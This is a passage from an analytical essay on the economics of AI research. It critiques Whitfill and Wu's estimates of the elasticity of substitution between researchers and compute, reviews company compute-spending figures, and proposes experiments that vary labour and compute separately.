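where w is the average wage and q is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 2, a doubling of wages relative to compute prices makes companies use four times as much compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu therefore regressed compute per worker on the relative price and read σ off the slope.

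Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, mostly for DeepMind and OpenAI. They gave each company its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies rather than differences between them. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook and include product and operations staff. Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. For compute prices, they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

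With raw compute as the input, σ was estimated at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

The alternative input is the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K/T, where T is the compute a company uses for training its models. One such experiment costs q · T/x, so the equation gains a term:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/q) + (1−σ) · ln T

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not help unless the number of experiments also increases.

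In the common test case, a σ of 2.58 gives a first jump of about 22, and progress then accelerates. A σ of zero means each experiment needs a strict minimum of compute, so the pace jumps only if there is spare compute. The table shows how the estimates changed when Whitfill and Wu varied the data or the method. Its two middle columns apply the raw-compute estimate to the test case.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | First jump | Length of the next doubling, relative to the last | σ with near-frontier experiments |
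|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | about 22 | 88% | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | about 12 | 94% | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | about 22 | 88% | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | about 20 | 88% | −0.01 |
| Different compute price | 0.89 | about 3 | 122% | −0.13 |
| Relative price predicted from local pay | 2.77 | about 23 | 88% | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute results are less consistent than that suggests. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't be statistically distinguished from 1, and a different way of calculating compute prices puts σ below 1.

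In the last row, Whitfill and Wu try to correct for reverse causation. If researchers become better at using compute, companies may raise both researchers' pay and compute budgets, which would look like substitution in the regression. Pay for skilled workers in the same area shouldn't depend on what happens inside one AI company, so Whitfill and Wu used it to predict the relative price. Local pay predicts that price well in the raw-compute version but only weakly in the other.

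The standard errors are probably also too small, because their correction for errors that persist within a company works poorly with only four companies.

### Why training compute reverses the answer

An input that becomes cheaper takes a growing share of spending when σ is above 1 and a shrinking share when σ is below 1. Compute's share of spending grew at these companies, which implies that σ is above 1 if compute was becoming cheaper and below 1 if it was becoming more expensive.

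Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so an experiment of a fixed size relative to the frontier became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls by 30% a year and training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, an experiment that uses 1% of a frontier run's compute costs about three times as much as it did the year before. The same rise in compute spending therefore implies that compute and labor are substitutes if the equation measures raw compute, and complements if it measures near-frontier experiments.

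Whitfill and Wu point out a possible way to choose between the two versions. If raw compute is the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on the relative price. When they added it, the coefficient fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This would be good evidence against the raw-compute version if they had measured research compute and training compute separately.

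### Research compute as a third of training compute

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they set research compute (K) at one third of training compute (T) for every company and year. They call K their coarsest variable. They also warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

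An error in the level of the ratio would not bias the estimate of σ. If the true ratio were nine instead of a third, the constants would absorb the difference, as they would any lasting difference between companies. The estimate is biased only if the ratio changed over time within a company.

But the assumption makes the check on raw compute unreliable. Suppose a company trains an unusually large model one year for reasons unrelated to prices. Because K is T/3, this raises both compute per worker on the left of the equation and T on the right. The regression is then using T to explain T, which leaves less variation for the relative price to explain. The coefficient on the relative price could therefore fall sharply even if raw compute were the right input and σ were 2.58.

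Putting T/3 in place of K shows what the near-frontier regression measures:

ln L = constant − σ · ln(w/q) + σ · ln T

The equation no longer includes research compute, so it describes only hiring. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcounts hardly varied with the relative price of labour. It provides no information about how many experiments companies ran.

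However, a constant number of experiments doesn't by itself make σ zero. If σ were zero, a fixed number of experiments would need a fixed number of researchers, but these companies were hiring rapidly. The regression can still return a value near zero because it estimates the coefficients on the relative price and on T separately. Theory requires them to add up to 1, so a σ of −0.10 needs a coefficient of 1.10 on ln T. With those coefficients, headcounts would have fallen as near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

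A rough calculation gives a more plausible value. Suppose staff double every year, wages stay level, and compute prices and training runs change as in the earlier example. The value of σ that fits these trends depends on what happened to the number of near-frontier experiments:

| Yearly change in near-frontier experiments | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| 20% rise | 0.45 |
| No change | 0.60 |
| 25% fall | 0.86 |
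| 36% fall | 1.00 |

The growth rates are illustrative, and the calculation attributes all hiring to prices. Still, it suggests that labour and near-frontier experiments are imperfect complements, unless the number of experiments was falling very fast. In the test case, a σ of 0.60 gives a first jump of 1.4 and a σ of 0.86 gives one of 2.5, and progress then fades in both cases.

Chan and colleagues rely on the near-frontier estimate when they conclude that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. This conclusion requires σ to be below 1 but doesn't require it to be zero, so it could hold despite the flaws in the estimate. It also requires that better software doesn't increase the number of experiments a company can run.

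### How companies divide their research compute

Whitfill and Wu probably misinterpreted the reported ratio of one to three. According to Epoch AI, the reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two. Epoch AI assumed that actual research spending was twice the reported $1 billion and added it to the training spending, for a total of $5 billion of research and development compute.

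It then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3, cost roughly $500 million in total. Most of the $3 billion for "training" must therefore have gone to other work, such as experiments, generating training data or training models that OpenAI never released. Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio to estimates of training compute for known models, and those estimates leave out this other work.

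According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. This ratio is 28 times the ratio of one third, but the difference is smaller when compute is measured in operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, which was probably the largest, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these gives $130 million at the low ends of the ranges and $1.2 billion at the high ends.

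Denain and Wu calculated similarly small shares from the stock-market filings of Z.ai and MiniMax. MiniMax's share is higher, but one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of it. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, though the lower figure is an underestimate because it excludes those models' final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. If companies of such different sizes all devote roughly a tenth to a fifth of their research compute to final runs, the ratio may be fairly stable as a company grows, which would partly justify assuming that it is constant. But we can't infer from one observation of each company whether the ratio changed at DeepMind between 2014 and 2024. It may have changed at OpenAI soon after the period these data cover, because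 Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

These figures also affect estimates of the compute share, γ. Ho and Whitfill's simpler calculation for OpenAI uses $1 billion for research compute. Replacing that with $4.5 billion would raise γ from 59% to 87%, and the first jump in the Cobb-Douglas test case would then be only 1.7. That jump is probably too low, because some of the $4.5 billion went to data and unreleased models, and the salary figure leaves out equity.

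Epoch AI also has spending figures for part of 2025 that include staff. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff, and Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff. After subtracting final runs, compute makes up about 70% of the remaining total at both companies. The share would be higher if the staff costs covered only researchers. For Anthropic, the estimates for 2025 are $4.1 billion for research compute, including final runs, and $2.9 billion for everything except compute. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had paid for research labour, compute's share would be 59%. A γ of two-thirds is therefore a reasonable reading of company budgets, though budgets are an imperfect guide to what compute contributes.

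### Anthropic's smaller training runs

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, but describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

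In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining. A commenter there notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions and suspects that Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, used more.

In the near-frontier form, which ties experiments to the size of training runs, smaller runs help progress because a growing supply of chips then allows more experiments at the frontier's scale. Anthropic's rapid progress without enormous runs is therefore not necessarily evidence against equations of this kind.

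In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million on H100 chips, at $2 per chip-hour and 25% of their peak speed. If research took 60% of Anthropic's compute, as in the 2025 estimates, that quarter's research spending would have paid for about 27 such runs, or 2,700 experiments each 1% as large.

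If the size of training runs stays fixed, quadrupling research compute quadruples both K and E. With the test case's values, the Cobb-Douglas form then gives a 1.7-fold rise in the pace of progress whichever input is used, so we can't use Kaplan's statement to decide which input is right. The statement does weaken an assumption the near-frontier estimate depends on, that research compute and training compute always grow together.

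It is also evidence against the extreme formula C = min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms eventually stop raising capability unless training compute grows, and it suggests that larger training runs contributed less to recent gains than they did in the decade before. But the runs may still have grown. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in a note quoted by Willison (2025), reports that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger. At the prices above, $30 million buys about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so later models could have used several times as much compute and stayed below 10^26.

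Kaplan's statement is even weaker evidence that software progress would continue at the same pace with a fixed supply of chips. Algorithmic progress can account for most of the growth in capabilities because a company is running many more experiments. A small final training run doesn't show that compute hardly matters, since it leaves out the experiments, which take up the largest part of the research budget.

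The same difficulty arises in explaining why Anthropic's research has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

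Tadepalli uses an illustrative Cobb-Douglas equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. If research compute grows fourfold in a year, the pace of progress rises 1.9-fold without any contribution from AI labour. Labour would have to grow 3.1-fold to have the same effect. Tadepalli also points out that better AI researchers give a company a reason to buy more chips for experiments, so the two inputs tend to rise together. If a company is increasing both, we can't tell from its acceleration what would happen if only labour grew.

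### Varying labour and compute separately

The most direct solution is the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose, in which companies vary each team's labour and compute at random. A company could give some teams ten times the usual labour, others ten times the compute, and others ten times both, then compare how much each team improves the same piece of software. With the values of the test case, the pace relative to an ordinary team would be:

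| Form | Tenfold labour | Tenfold compute | Tenfold both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, or a use multiplier | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Discovery multiplier, μ = 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Strict minimum, no spare compute or labour | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |

Measuring σ requires the teams that get more of both labour and compute. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the effect of increasing both equals the two separate effects multiplied together. If the combined effect is larger than that product, labour and compute are complements, and if it is smaller, they are substitutes. This comparison doesn't require data on wages or chip prices, or the assumption that companies minimise costs. It can't distinguish the Cobb-Douglas form from a discovery multiplier, because the effects multiply in both.

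A variant would test whether experiments must grow with frontier models. Teams with equal labour and compute would try to improve training runs of different sizes, say 10^22 and 10^24 operations. If raw compute is the right input, the size of the run shouldn't affect the pace of progress. If near-frontier experiments are the right input and x is constant, the teams working on the larger run can do only a hundredth as many experiments. Their progress would be about 6 times slower in the Cobb-Douglas form and 16 times slower under a strict minimum. Better extrapolation from small runs would shrink the gap, so the result would also show how far x can rise.

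Random assignment has practical problems. Teams share ideas, so a discovery by a well-equipped team soon helps the others and hides the advantage of being well equipped. A trial lasting a few weeks would also miss gains that take longer, such as new ways of working with unusually few chips per researcher. Teams of AI agents would be easier to isolate from one another. Trammell's proposed test, which gives the same problem to increasingly large groups of agents, could also measure σ if the experimenters varied each group's compute as well as its size.

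It would be much cheaper to ask research managers to estimate how much faster their team would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, and twice both. Their answers would give rough exponents for labour and compute, and the third would also test whether doubling both inputs speeds up progress by more than λ alone implies.

They would reveal very little about σ, however. In the test case, doubling labour raises the pace by 14% if σ is 0.83, 15% if it is 1, and 17% if it is 2.58, and no manager can guess that precisely. Questions about a tenfold or hundredfold change would distinguish the forms better, but managers have no experience of such changes. Managers would also need to know whether the company's training runs grow along with the extra compute, because in the near-frontier form larger runs would cancel the benefit of that compute.

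A sudden change in a company's compute would provide evidence from real work. It could separate a use multiplier from a discovery multiplier and show whether experiments have to grow with training runs. Suppose a new data centre gives a company ten times the compute while its staff stays the same. In the Cobb-Douglas form with raw compute, the pace of progress rises 2.5-fold. In the near-frontier version, the pace rises that much only if training runs stay the same size. If they also grow tenfold, the pace doesn't change.

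Companies choose when to order chips, and they may order more when research looks promising. Construction delays are more useful for measuring compute's effect on progress, because a late power connection has little to do with the quality of the research. Researchers could compare progress before and after a delayed data centre opened if the company recorded how it divided the new chips and how much work its AI agents were doing.

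To separate the efficiency gain from the effect of a larger training run, a company also needs to train a model with the new algorithms at the old scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. If the company then trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations, and the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

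On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is about three-quarters of the larger one, so r would fall by a quarter. In the reconstruction from LSTMs, it would fall by about half. Davidson guesses that companies compare new algorithms with recent ones every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so the correction would be small. The companies can already check this, and Davidson asks them to publish the result.

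AI companies could also publish the missing data on research compute over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Like OpenAI's 2024 budget, a single snapshot doesn't show how the allocation changes over time. Regular figures from several companies, with experiments separated from final training runs, would let economists repeat Whitfill and Wu's regression without assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute.
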